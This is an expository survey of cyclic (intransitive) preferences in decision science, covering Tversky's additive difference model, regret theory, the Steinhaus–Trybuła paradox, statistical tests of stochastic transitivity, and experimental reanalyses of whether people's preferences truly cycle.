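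Tversky illustrates this with a man buying a compact car for $2,089. The salesman offers him power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, and each time the extra cost seems negligible next to the price of the car. He ends up with a car that costs $2,593. He might then prefer the basic car, because he isn't willing to pay $504 for the extras together.

Suppose each extra costs $100 and counts for 2 points, while a price difference of k hundred dollars counts for k² points. Adding one extra gains 2 points and loses 1, so he keeps adding them. But choosing three extras over none gains 6 points and loses 9. He therefore prefers one extra to none, two to one, three to two, and none to three. He may never notice this cycle because, as Tversky points out, people usually choose in sequence and don't go back to options they have rejected.

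Tversky also proved exactly when the model is transitive. It is always transitive if the options differ on only one attribute. With two attributes, it is transitive only if the two functions are the same apart from their units, so that φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive t. The car buyer's cycle would disappear if k extras counted for 2k² points, since 2k² is always more than k². With three or more attributes, the model is transitive only if every function is linear.

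One curved function among three or more attributes is therefore enough to create a cycle somewhere among the possible options. Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that people typically don't respond linearly to differences in magnitude, which suggests that most people who choose this way could be led into a cycle. This doesn't show how often they would come across one in ordinary life. Tversky thought that an experimenter who didn't know the shape of the functions might find the cycles very difficult to locate.

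People have good reasons to compare options one attribute at a time. It is easier to say how far two job candidates differ in intelligence than to judge the combined worth of one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability. People can also ignore differences that roughly cancel out. Tversky expected voters to be more likely to judge each political candidate as a whole if the candidates give separate speeches, and more likely to compare them issue by issue if they debate one issue at a time. If he is right, the same voter could have transitive preferences after the speeches and cyclic ones after the debate.

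Ranyard, Montgomery and Konstantinidis (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, fitted a simplified version of the model to six replications of Tversky's gamble experiment. This version fitted most participants' choices very well, including those of many people who violated weak stochastic transitivity. Many of the transitive participants seemed to have compared the gambles on a single attribute, so transitive choices don't show that someone valued each option separately.

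### Regret

The attributes in a comparison can also be states of the world, such as the possible results of a horse race. Suppose three states are equally likely and three gambles pay these amounts in dollars:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

According to regret theory, which David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, people care about what they get and also about what they would have got if they had chosen differently. They regret a choice that turns out worse and rejoice at one that turns out better. They therefore compare two gambles state by state. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008) give a general formula that covers the theory. When the probabilities pᵢ are known, a person prefers A to B if and only if

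p₁ψ(a₁,b₁) + p₂ψ(a₂,b₂) + … + pₙψ(aₙ,bₙ) > 0

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the payoffs in state i. The function ψ measures how strongly the person feels the difference between two payoffs, and ψ(a,b) = −ψ(b,a).

Suppose large differences count more than proportionally, so a $1 difference counts for 1 point but a $2 difference counts for 4. Since the states are equally likely, we can just add up the points.

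- A against B: A is $2 ahead in state 1 and $1 behind in the other two. The total is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so she prefers A.
- B against C: B is $2 ahead in state 2 and $1 behind in the other two. The total is again 2, so she prefers B.
- C against A: C is $2 ahead in state 3 and $1 behind in the other two. The total is again 2, so she prefers C.

The squares are only an example, and for any ψ the total in all three comparisons is ψ(3,1) − ψ(3,2) − ψ(2,1). Her preferences cycle in this direction whenever one difference of $2 matters more than two differences of $1. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2014) call a function with this property convex, and say that ψ should be convex to explain the common departures from expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk. If two differences of $1 matter more than one of $2, the cycle runs the other way, as in a similar example by Bar-Hillel and Margalit.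 If ψ(x,y) is u(x) − u(y), the formula gives expected utility, which cannot produce cycles. The total is then zero, and she is indifferent among the gambles.

This cycle is odd because each gamble pays $1, $2 or $3 with equal probability, so standard theories treat all three as equally good. The cycle depends entirely on which payoffs occur together. If a separate die decided each gamble, A would be as likely to pay any given amount more than B as to pay that much less, and the points would cancel out. Regret theory therefore predicts a cycle here when the gambles depend on the same event, but not when each depends on a separate event.

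Regret can also produce a cycle in combination with an ordinary interest in money. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe an investor who could gain $800 on shares she bought yesterday, $900 on a portfolio she hasn't touched in months, or $1,000 on the half of a shareholding that she didn't sell yesterday. She might prefer the $800 to the $900 because she would feel pleased with her timing, and the $900 to the $1,000 because she would regret having sold the other half. But she might prefer the $1,000 to the $800 because the extra $200 makes up for the regret.

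Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, found systematic violations of transitivity in an experiment designed to rule out several other explanations, but later experiments have cast doubt on the result. Regret theory also needs an extra rule for choosing among three or more gambles, because pairwise comparisons may leave no best option. Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, proposed a more general version to address this problem.

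### Choosing the likelier winner

Preferences can also cycle when each option depends on a separate random draw. Suppose two players choose different sets from {2,4,9}, {1,6,8} and {3,5,7}. Each draws a number at random from her own set, and the higher number wins a fixed prize. Any two sets give nine equally likely pairs of numbers.

- {2,4,9} beats {1,6,8} in five of them, because 2 and 4 each beat 1, and 9 beats all three numbers.
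- {1,6,8} beats {3,5,7} in five, because 6 beats 3 and 5, and 8 beats all three.
- {3,5,7} beats {2,4,9} in five, because 3 beats 2, while 5 and 7 each beat 2 and 4.

A player who wants the better chance of winning should therefore have cyclic preferences over the sets, even though the numbers in each set average 5. This is an example of the Steinhaus–Trybuła paradox, which the mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła described in 1959.

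*Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) retells a finance example in which a fund manager wants to pick whichever of two portfolios is more likely to do better.

- Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise.
- Portfolio B pays $3 million for certain.
- Portfolio C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise.

All three have an expected value of $3 million. A beats B with probability 2/3, and B beats C with probability 2/3. C beats A with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9, because C wins if it pays $5 million, or if it pays $2 million and A pays $1 million.

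The three probabilities cannot all exceed (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%. The portfolios reach this limit if A pays $4 million with probability 61.8% and C pays $5 million with probability 38.2%. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 61.8%. The limit is lower than the two-thirds majorities in Condorcet's cycle because the portfolios pay out independently of each other. If the options depend on the same states, as in the regret example, each can beat the next in two states out of three.

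Like counting attributes, choosing the likelier winner ignores how large the differences are. Whether that makes sense depends on the person's goal. The statistician Colin Blyth suggested that someone might reasonably choose between two pies by asking which is more likely to taste better. Bar-Hillel and Margalit accept that people may pursue this goal, but find it implausible for pies. Most people would rather eat a delicious pie that isn't the best on the tray than a horrible one that is. The mechanism is most convincing for contests where only the winner matters, such as a race someone has bet on or a job in which the best performer gets a bonus. Butler and Pogrebna think it may also help explain choices between ordinary lotteries. In one set of lotteries that they designed with the paradox in mind, slightly more than half of the answer patterns were cyclic.

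### When a rule that cycles improves accuracy

A rule that produces cycles can still work well for most choices. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, argue this for a process they call selective integration. A person considers the attributes one after another and keeps a running total for each option. On each attribute, she counts the higher value in full but multiplies the lower value by 1 − w, where w lies between 0 and 1.

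Suppose the numbers in each row of the regret table are now scores on three equally important attributes, and w is one half. When A = (3,2,1) is compared with B = (1,3,2), A keeps its 3 but its 2 and 1 are halved, for a total of 4.5. B keeps its 3 and 2 but its 1 is halved, for a total of 5.5. She therefore prefers B to A, and by the same calculation C to B and A to C. This cycle runs opposite to the regret cycle because the option that is better on more attributes now has the advantage.

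Halving the lower value on each attribute discards information, but it can protect a choice against errors. Suppose one option scores 5 on each of three attributes and the other scores 4. Their true totals are 15 and 12. After halving, the totals are 15 and 6, so a random error of a given size in the final comparison is much less likely to reverse the result. Halving can also make the worse option win when the better one is ahead on fewer attributes. Scores of 4, 4 and 6 total 14, and scores of 5, 5 and 1 total 11, but after halving the totals are 10 and 10.5.

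Tsetsos and colleagues used simulations to test when selective integration, which discounts lower values, improves accuracy. When the only noise was in the incoming values, counting every value in full was most accurate. When the running totals were also noisy, some discounting was best, and the ideal amount increased with that noise but decreased with noise in the incoming values. The result supports selective integration only for people whose noise arises mostly late in the process, in the running totals. Participants with more estimated late noise did discount lower values more heavily. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* also reports that such discounting adapts to noise in the decision.

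Tsetsos and colleagues also tested whether people choose this way. In one experiment, 28 people watched two series of nine bars and earned money for picking the series with the greater average height. In some trials the averages were equal, but one series had the taller bar in six of the nine pairs. People chose that series 61% to 63% of the time. Showing the bars more slowly had little effect, so haste doesn't seem to explain it. In another experiment, 21 people chose repeatedly among three job candidates, with bars showing the candidates' scores on three attributes, and 11 of them significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Only three had significant violations on a stricter test based on the triangle inequality, but the researchers considered that test too insensitive for their task.

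The interpretation is open to some doubt. *Recasting a biologically motivated computational model within a Fechnerian and random utility framework* (2017) reinterprets selective integration and connects it to two probabilistic models of transitive preference.

The cycles did not make participants less accurate, because the series in those trials had equal averages and neither choice was wrong. In other trials, one series was taller on average, and people were less accurate when that series lost most of the pairwise comparisons.

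## How can a cyclic preference be told from error or a change of mind?

Transitivity is a condition on fixed preferences, so it does not directly apply to someone who faces the same pair 20 times and picks A over B only 14 times. To test it, a researcher needs a model of how preferences lead to choices that vary. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) calls this Luce's challenge, which is to restate transitivity in terms of probabilities and then find statistics that suit the restated version.

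Choices can form a cycle even when nobody has a cyclic preference. A person may simply make mistakes. Her preferences may also change between choices, which *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) calls random preferences. Or the data may combine choices from people with different preferences, which the paper calls preference heterogeneity.

Counting cycles isn't enough to tell a cyclic preference from an error or a change of mind, because a single answer can create many cycles. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine someone who prefers the higher of any two numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If she prefers 0 over 2, she has one cyclic triple. If she instead prefers 0 over 101, she has 100. In either case, changing that one answer would make her preferences transitive.

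Researchers testing regret theory have often treated a surplus of the predicted cycle over the opposite cycle as evidence of cyclic preferences. Error can also produce this surplus because, as with May's marriage partners, one cycle requires a single mistake and its opposite requires two. If a person has the order ABC and makes a mistake on each choice 10% of the time, the probability of the one-mistake cycle is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%, and that of the two-mistake cycle is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9%.

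### One fixed order, plus error

The simplest models give each option a fixed utility and let the person sometimes pick the worse option. In the Bradley–Terry model, which economists know as the logit model, the probability of choosing A over B is

p(A,B) = exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))]

If the two options have equal utility, she picks each half the time, and the larger the gap, the more often she picks the one with higher utility. The odds that she picks A over B are exp(u(A) − u(B)). Utility differences add, so the odds multiply. If she picks A over B two-thirds of the time (odds of 2 to 1) and B over C 60% of the time (3 to 2), she must pick A over C 75% of the time (3 to 1).

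The model implies weak stochastic transitivity. If she picks A over B at least half the time, u(A) is at least u(B), and if she picks B over C at least half the time, u(B) is at least u(C). So u(A) is at least u(C), and she picks A over C at least half the time. The model also implies strong stochastic transitivity, because the utility gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C.

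That is too strict for many real choices. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gives the example of a person who is indifferent between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome. She would always take Rome plus a dollar over Rome alone. The Bradley–Terry model therefore implies that she would nearly always take Rome plus a dollar over Paris, but she would still pick Paris about half the time.

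Weak stochastic transitivity holds exactly when there is a utility function u such that a person picks x over y at least half the time if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y). It therefore fits anyone who has one fixed order and makes mistakes less than half the time on every pair, even if some pairs are much harder than others. Tversky used it as his test of transitivity for gambles.

The test ignores the difference between choosing an option 51% of the time and choosing it 99% of the time. It can also mislead when choices are close to even. Suppose someone is indifferent among three options and chooses between them by tossing a coin. Her majority choices will form a cycle a quarter of the time, whether she faces each pair 21 times or 201 times. A researcher therefore has to check whether a violation is larger than chance would produce, and Regenwetter and colleagues warn that some tests of weak stochastic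 transitivity produce far too many false positives in small samples.

### An adviser who changes her mind

Even a genuine violation of weak stochastic transitivity doesn't prove that a person has cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with Jim, a student who meets his thesis adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two meeting places each time. He offers each pair 30 times. She picks the alumni centre (A) over the business library (B) 20 times, the library over the coffee shop (C) 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. Her majority choices form a cycle, so Jim begins to doubt that she is rational.

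She explains that she picks whichever place is closer to where she is teaching. On Mondays she teaches next to the alumni centre, and the places from nearest to farthest are A, B, C. On Wednesdays the order is B, C, A, and on Fridays it is C, A, B. These are the rankings of Condorcet's three voters, with days instead of people. Her preference is transitive on each day, and her reason for it never changes.

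Jim is also thinking of switching to Bob's adviser, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but someone who simply picks the closer place could not make them, because the triangle inequality would require him to pick A over C at least 80% of the time.

Jim's adviser fits a mixture model, in which a person has different total orders with certain probabilities. The probability of choosing A over B is the total probability of the orders that rank A above B:

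p(A,B) = P(ABC) + P(ACB) + P(CAB)

For Jim's adviser, this is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or two thirds. Any mixture of total orders obeys the triangle inequality. With up to five options the converse also holds, so checking every triple is a complete test. According to *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, a complete test takes 910 inequalities for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight.

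Regenwetter and colleagues also measured how well their test detects violations when a person chooses 20 times from each pair of five gambles. They picked 1,000 sets of choice probabilities at random from those that no mixture of orders could produce, and simulated data from each. The test rejected the mixture model in 76.6% of cases. That is reasonably good, though people's cyclic preferences may be harder to detect than randomly chosen violations.

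### Many people treated as one

Differences between people have the same effect as one person's changes of mind. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people chose once from every pair of 17 snacks. The group preferred M&M's to Fruit Snacks, Fruit Snacks to Reese's, and Reese's to M&M's, each by 18 to 13. No error rate below one half can explain this cycle if the group is modelled as one person with a fixed order, but differences in taste easily can. The three majorities add up to 54 votes, well within the 62 that 31 people with total orders could supply.

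Pooling can also make choices look harder than they are. In the same data, 84% of people chose KitKat over M&M's and 58% chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, but only 61% chose KitKat over Fruit Snacks. The Bradley–Terry model requires at least 84%. This pattern could arise even if everyone chose without error, as long as some people prefer chocolate, others prefer fruit, and most like KitKat more than M&M's. A modeller who saw only the pooled data might conclude instead that people find it difficult to compare chocolate with fruit.

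Si found that the pooled choices violated strong stochastic transitivity in 42% of the 680 triples of snacks and weak stochastic transitivity in 4%, but never violated the triangle inequality. A separate task, in which the participants compared each snack with a 3 Musketeers bar ten times, confirmed that their tastes differed. Nine people always preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six always had the opposite preferences.

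Many datasets don't record who made each choice. Si also examined 192,000 judgments about which of two distorted images looked more like an original. The researchers who collected the judgments had used the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate one similarity score per image. The pooled judgments violated strong stochastic transitivity in about 30% of triples but the triangle inequality in only 0.1%.

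This is good evidence that differences between people are enough to explain the pooled results, but it isn't evidence that every participant had transitive preferences. The snack eaters chose only once from each pair, so if one of them gave cyclic answers, we can't tell directly from the data whether she made a mistake.

### Asking twice

The share of times a person chooses each option can hide cyclic preferences. Birnbaum describes someone who has the cycle A over B, B over C and C over A a third of the time, the opposite cycle a third of the time, and the order ABC the rest of the time. She makes each of the choices A over B, B over C and A over C two-thirds of the time. These shares satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, although her preferences are cyclic two-thirds of the time. Someone with the order ABC two-thirds of the time and CBA the rest of the time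 would produce the same shares.

To tell these two people apart, a researcher has to look at which answers each person gives together. If both answer all three questions in one sitting without error, the first often gives a cycle and the second never does.

The true-and-error model uses these combinations of answers, and it uses repeated questions to estimate how often people make errors. In *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) assume that a person's true preferences can change between blocks of trials but not within one, so if she answers the same question differently within a block, she must have made an error.

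Let e be the probability of an error on a particular question. A person changes her answer if she makes an error only the first time, which has probability e(1 − e), or only the second time, which has the same probability. The reversal rate is therefore

2e(1 − e)

The chance that a person reverses her choice when offered the same pair twice doesn't depend on which option she truly prefers. An error rate of 10% produces reversals 18% of the time, so a researcher who observes 18% reversals can infer an error rate of 10%. An error rate of 90% would also produce 18% reversals, but the model includes the assumption that people are right more often than wrong.

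The person with the order ABC and a 10% error rate shows one cycle 8.1% of the time and the other 0.9% of the time, for a total of 9%. To show the same cycle in two rounds, she has to make the same mistakes twice, which has a probability of 0.081² + 0.009², or about 0.7%. In a large group of people like her, about 9% will give cyclic answers in the first round, and only about one in 14 of those will repeat their cycle in the second. If instead 9% of the group truly have cyclic preferences and nobody makes mistakes, 9% will again give cyclic answers in the first round, but all of those people will repeat their cycle.

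In a real experiment, the researcher has to estimate the preferences and the error rates together. Three questions have eight possible patterns of answers, six transitive and two cyclic. The model estimates how many people truly hold each pattern of preferences and how often people make errors on each question. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky Decision Making*, point out that this takes ten independent parameters, but asking each question once provides only seven independent numbers. Asking each question twice gives 64 possible combinations of answers, which is enough to estimate the parameters and test the model. The researcher can then set the frequencies of the two cyclic patterns to zero and see whether the model fits significantly worse.

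The method depends on people making their second choice without relying on their first. Birnbaum and colleagues used slightly different gambles for the second version of each question and put other questions in between. They also swapped the positions of the options, so a consistent person had to press the opposite button the second time. These precautions reduce the effects of memory and careless clicking, but someone who misreads a question in the same way twice will still seem to have a true preference.

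Jim could use this method by asking his adviser each question twice on the same day. She would give the same answer both times, so he would estimate an error rate of zero and find three transitive orders, each occurring a third of the time.

Bob's adviser might also have transitive preferences. Birnbaum uses the same percentages to show that error alone can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose the adviser has the fixed preference order ABC but makes mistakes 10% of the time on A against B and on B against C, and 30% of the time on A against C. He would then pick A over C 70% of the time, and if asked to choose between them twice in one day, he would reverse his choice 42% of the time.

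### How quickly do preferences change?

Supporters of the mixture model and of the true-and-error model disagree about whether repeated choices are independent. The statistical test of the mixture model treats each choice as an independent draw with fixed probabilities, as if the person picked a new order at random before every question. If Jim's adviser did this, her answers to the three questions would form a cycle a third of the time, even though she had a transitive order at every moment. In the true-and-error model, she keeps the same preferences for a whole session, so her answers can form a cycle only if she makes an error or her preferences are cyclic.

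In Birnbaum's experiment, 22 people answered each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. For 21 of them, answers differed more between sessions that were further apart, and this correlation was significant for 15. This is strong evidence that preferences can drift over many sessions.

It is weaker evidence about the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, in which people made all their choices in one session. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) defended the assumption that the answers in that experiment were independent. They counted how often each person's choice from a pair changed from one presentation to the next. If the answers are independent and someone picks an option with probability p each time, each of the 19 steps between 20 answers has a 2p(1 − p) chance of a change, so the expected number of changes is 38p(1 − p). The count differed significantly from this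 in 17 of 540 tests, or about 3%, which is no more than chance would produce. However, the test can miss moderate departures from independence. Someone who picks each option half the time should change her answer 9.5 times on average, but any number from 6 to 13 passes the test.

Cha and colleagues also criticised two tests that Birnbaum had used to argue that those choices were not independent. In their simulations, the distribution of results depended on the choice probabilities even when the choices were independent. The tests also gave different results for the same participants on other sets of gambles. They add that the triangle inequality doesn't require constant probabilities, because if a person's mixture of orders changes during an experiment, her average choices still come from a mixture of orders. This argument supports the inequality, but it doesn't justify the statistical test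 or the conclusion that someone who satisfies the inequality has transitive preferences.

The true-and-error model could fail too if people change their minds within a session. In *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, Birnbaum and Quan (2020) simulated data from 57 models, some of which violated the true-and-error model's assumptions. Birnbaum reports that the analysis still correctly identified whether the simulated preferences were transitive.

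### How much error is too much?

Repeating the questions works well only if people don't make too many mistakes. The table compares a person who ranks the options A, B, C with a person who has a true cycle, assuming both have the same error rate on every question.

| Error rate | Order ABC: shows a cycle once | Order ABC: same cycle twice | True cycle: shows a cycle once | True cycle: same cycle twice |
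|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0% | 0.7% | 73.0% | 53.1% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 1.7% | 52.0% | 26.2% |
| 30% | 21.0% | 2.6% | 37.0% | 11.8% |
| 45% | 24.8% | 3.1% | 25.8% | 3.6% |

At an error rate of 10%, a researcher can usually tell the two people apart after two rounds of answers. At 45%, it would take thousands of rounds. At exactly 50%, every pattern of answers is equally likely whatever the person prefers, so no data could count against transitivity.

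Regenwetter and colleagues therefore object to explaining away cycles with large error rates. They note that Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti, who in 1993 attributed the cycles in regret experiments to error, had to allow error rates above 25%. At a 25% error rate, a person with a total order gives cyclic answers almost 19% of the time. Some of these errors may not be mistakes. A person who is indifferent between two options but has to choose one may reverse her choice half the time, which the true-and-error model would treat as an error rate of 50%. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people say that they are indifferent.

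But a mixture model without error treats every mistaken choice as a change in preference. Noise can make stable preferences look inconsistent. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) examines 323 earlier experiments that compared people's choices with the values they put on the options. Given an estimate of the average preference, the choices were largely consistent with stable preferences.

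To measure how much a model allows, one can generate choice probabilities at random and count how many the model could produce. Si calculated this for models of individual choice and models of groups of people with different preferences. With up to six options, the figures for groups also apply to mixtures of total orders.

| Options | Strong stochastic transitivity | Moderate | Weak | Mixture of orders |
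|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 9.2% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 0.5% | 11.7% | 4.8% |

The mixture model is harder to satisfy than weak stochastic transitivity, even though it lets a person change her mind as often as she likes. Si shows that, with up to six options, letting each person also make errors makes no difference, provided those errors obey strong stochastic transitivity.

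Allowing any error rate below one half on each pair makes the model much less informative. A person with the order ABC could always pick A over B and B over C, but pick C over A almost half the time. In a group of such people, the shares choosing A over B, B over C and C over A can add up to nearly 2.5, instead of at most 2, so even a cycle with three 80% majorities would be compatible with transitive preferences. With three options, this model could produce about 96% of all possible sets of choice probabilities.

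Using more options makes transitivity easier to refute but the true-and-error model harder to apply. With five options, two rounds of answers have more than a million possible combinations, so almost none would occur in an experiment. Researchers can avoid this problem by analysing only the ten choice shares, as Regenwetter and colleagues do, but then they have to assume that repeated choices are independent.

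## How often are people's preferences really cyclic?

The methods in the last section can lead to very different conclusions about the same people. Much of the argument has been about one set of gambles, and in particular the eight students Tversky selected because they seemed likely to have cyclic preferences.

### Tversky's eight participants, tested again

Tversky reported that five of the eight participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found a mistake in his statistics. Weak stochastic transitivity only sets limits on a person's choice probabilities. If the observed choices fall outside those limits, the best-fitting transitive probabilities lie on the boundary, and the standard table for judging the misfit no longer applies. With a corrected test, Iverson and Falmagne found a significant violation in only one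 of the eight. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

The correction was too cautious. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) applied newer methods to the same question and found significant violations in three of the eight.

Regenwetter and colleagues tested instead whether a mixture of total orders could have produced the choices. Six of the eight participants made choices that violated the triangle inequality, but the violation was statistically significant for only one of them and borderline for another.

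In 2014, Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober used Bayes factors to compare each transitive model with one that allows any choice probabilities. A Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the data are under one model than under another. They found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six participants and against the triangle inequality for three. The table gives the figures that Ranyard and colleagues report for both kinds of test. A p-value below 0.05 or a Bayes factor below about a third counts against transitivity.

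| Participant | Weak stochastic transitivity: p-value | Triangle inequality: p-value | Weak stochastic transitivity: Bayes factor | Triangle inequality: Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.34 | below 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 2.76 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |
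| 7 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 16.48 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.67 | 18.24 |

Participants 3 and 6 do badly on every test, and participants 7 and 8 pass every one. The results for the other four depend on the method. Participant 1 broke six triangle inequalities, but none by more than 0.15, so a mixture at the edge of what the model allows fits well enough, and the p-value is 0.34. The Bayes factor, however, is ten to one against the model, because it averages over all the probabilities the model allows, most of which fit badly. According to *Testing transitivity in choice under risk* (Birnbaum and Schmidt, 2010), even Iverson changed his view, concluding with two colleagues from a Bayesian analysis in 2006 that some of the eight were intransitive.

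Tversky did not test the ten people he screened out. If all ten had transitive preferences, these analyses imply that between two and six of the 18 people, or 11% to 33%, had cyclic preferences.

### The same gambles without screening

Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used Tversky's gambles with payoffs in 2007 dollars, a second set of cash gambles with equal expected values, and a third set with prizes such as paperbacks or about 40 coffees. Each student chose 20 times from every pair in each set and made 818 choices in all.

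One student significantly violated the triangle inequality in both cash sets, and nobody did with the other prizes. The researchers point out that 54 tests at the 5% level should produce two or three false alarms, but here both violations came from the same student, with p-values below 0.01. If everyone's choices came from mixtures of orders and the two tests were independent, the chance that any of the 18 students would have p-values that low in both cash sets would be less than 1 in 500. So this student probably did choose in a way that no mixture of orders allows. The student's preferences still may not have been cyclic, because a fixed order with many errors on one pair can also violate the triangle inequality, as Bob's adviser showed.

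### Two experiments that looked for cycles and found few

Birnbaum and Schmidt tested a cycle that two theories of risky choice predicted. Both theories assume that people treat a gamble differently when the alternative is a sure sum. The experiment used three options:

- A: a 50% chance of $100
- B: a 90% chance of $50
- C: $37 for sure

With parameters that explain other well-known results, the theories predict that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In total, 127 students and 162 people recruited online answered each question twice, with the options switching positions the second time. The students repeated everything about 20 minutes later. Two more series of questions used slightly different amounts for B and C.

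In the students' first round, nine gave cyclic answers on the first set of questions and eight on the second, but only two gave the same cycle both times. The share of students with cyclic preferences, as estimated by the true-and-error model, was below 2%. A transitive model, which allows no cyclic preferences, fitted about as well, and none of nine tests rejected it. The experiment could have detected a small minority with cyclic preferences, because people reversed only about 13% of their choices. Birnbaum and Schmidt calculated that three more students who consistently showed the predicted cycle would have been enough to reject the transitive model.

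This is strong evidence against that cycle. It is weaker evidence about other cycles, because about two-thirds of people preferred B to A, which is incompatible with the predicted cycle. A researcher who gives everyone the same gambles can easily miss the range in which a particular person would cycle.

Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2013), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, dealt with this problem by building separate gambles for each of 54 students in Rotterdam. They first found an amount x₁ that made the student indifferent between two gambles. One paid x₁ with probability 1/3 and €11 otherwise, and the other paid €20 with probability 1/3 and €16 otherwise. The increase from €20 to x₁ therefore made up for getting €11 instead of €16. They then replaced €20 with x₁ to find x₂, and continued in this way for five steps in total. Each step made up for the same loss, so all five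 should have felt equally large to that student. Starting from €20, the average amounts were about €33, €45, €60, €75 and €90.

The researchers also measured how much weight students gave to large differences. For 35 of the 50 students in this part of the analysis, a large difference counted for more than the smaller differences that made it up added together, which is the condition under which regret theory predicts cycles. Each student then faced 14 triples of gambles, built from their own amounts like the earlier regret example, so that anyone who gave large differences this extra weight should cycle in all 14. Six of the triples also tested a theory by Graham Loomes, in which people give too little weight to differences between similar options.

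Cycles made up between 5.6% and 18.6% of the answer patterns, depending on the triple, and averaged about 10%. Error alone could explain this. Students reversed 27% of the choices they faced twice in this part of the experiment. If a person has a fixed ranking and is equally likely to make an error on every question, she gives cyclic answers half as often as she reverses a choice. A 27% reversal rate would therefore produce about 13.5% cycles even if nobody had cyclic preferences.

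Ten students gave clearly more or clearly less than proportional weight to large differences. Among them, cycles in the direction predicted by the two cyclic theories became more common as the departure from proportionality grew, but none of the ten cycled in more than three of the 14 triples. Prospect theory, a transitive theory in which people weight probabilities unevenly, predicted 55.9% of the choices, while the two cyclic theories did no better than chance.

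Mistakes in the first stage of this method carry over into the triples, and errors are frequent because the gambles in each triple are close in value. Still, the method was more likely than earlier experiments to detect the cycles that regret theory predicts, and it found very few. The earlier experiments found cycles in about 20% of answer patterns, but some of these may have come from event-splitting, in which people give more weight to an outcome when a table lists it under two states instead of one. Baillon and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the number of states the same.

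### A triple where most people gave cyclic answers

Butler and Pogrebna had more success with 100 students at the University of Warwick. They used the Steinhaus–Trybuła paradox as a guide in designing 11 triples of lotteries, and asked each question twice with another task in between. The fourth triple produced by far the most cycles:

- X: a 2/3 chance of £15, otherwise £3
- Y: £10 for sure
- Z: a 1/3 chance of £27, otherwise £5

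In this triple, 59% of students gave cyclic answers the first time and 60% the second. The transitive explanations in the last section don't easily account for such a high rate. People who drew a new preference order at random before each question would give cyclic answers at most a third of the time. People with fixed orders could approach half, but only if they never made a mistake on two of the questions and answered the third almost at random.

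A much smaller share, 26%, gave the same cycle both times, though this is still far above the 3% that coin-tossing would produce. In the other ten triples, between 4% and 35% of students gave cyclic answers in a given round, and between 1% and 17% repeated the same cycle. The control triple, which resembled standard lotteries from earlier research, had the lowest rate, with one student in 100 repeating a cycle.

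The most common pattern in the fourth triple was to choose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. This is the opposite of the cycle the paradox suggests, in which someone who always picks the likelier winner chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Birnbaum reanalysed the data in 2020 with the true-and-error model. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) reports that he still found significant violations of transitivity, but that they did not fit Butler and Pogrebna's explanation. It also cites later work in which Birnbaum found that most people were consistent with transitivity, but 7 out of 22 had cyclic preferences at least part of the time.

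So some of these cycles pass the test that eliminated most of Birnbaum and Schmidt's. But they are the best result from 11 attempts, and the researchers admit they chose the amounts partly by informed guesswork.

### The newer case for real cycles

Ranyard and colleagues reanalyzed choices between Tversky's gambles, using his data and data from four replications. Earlier analyses had mostly tested whether a transitive model could fit the choices. Ranyard and colleagues also tested whether a specific cyclic model would fit better.

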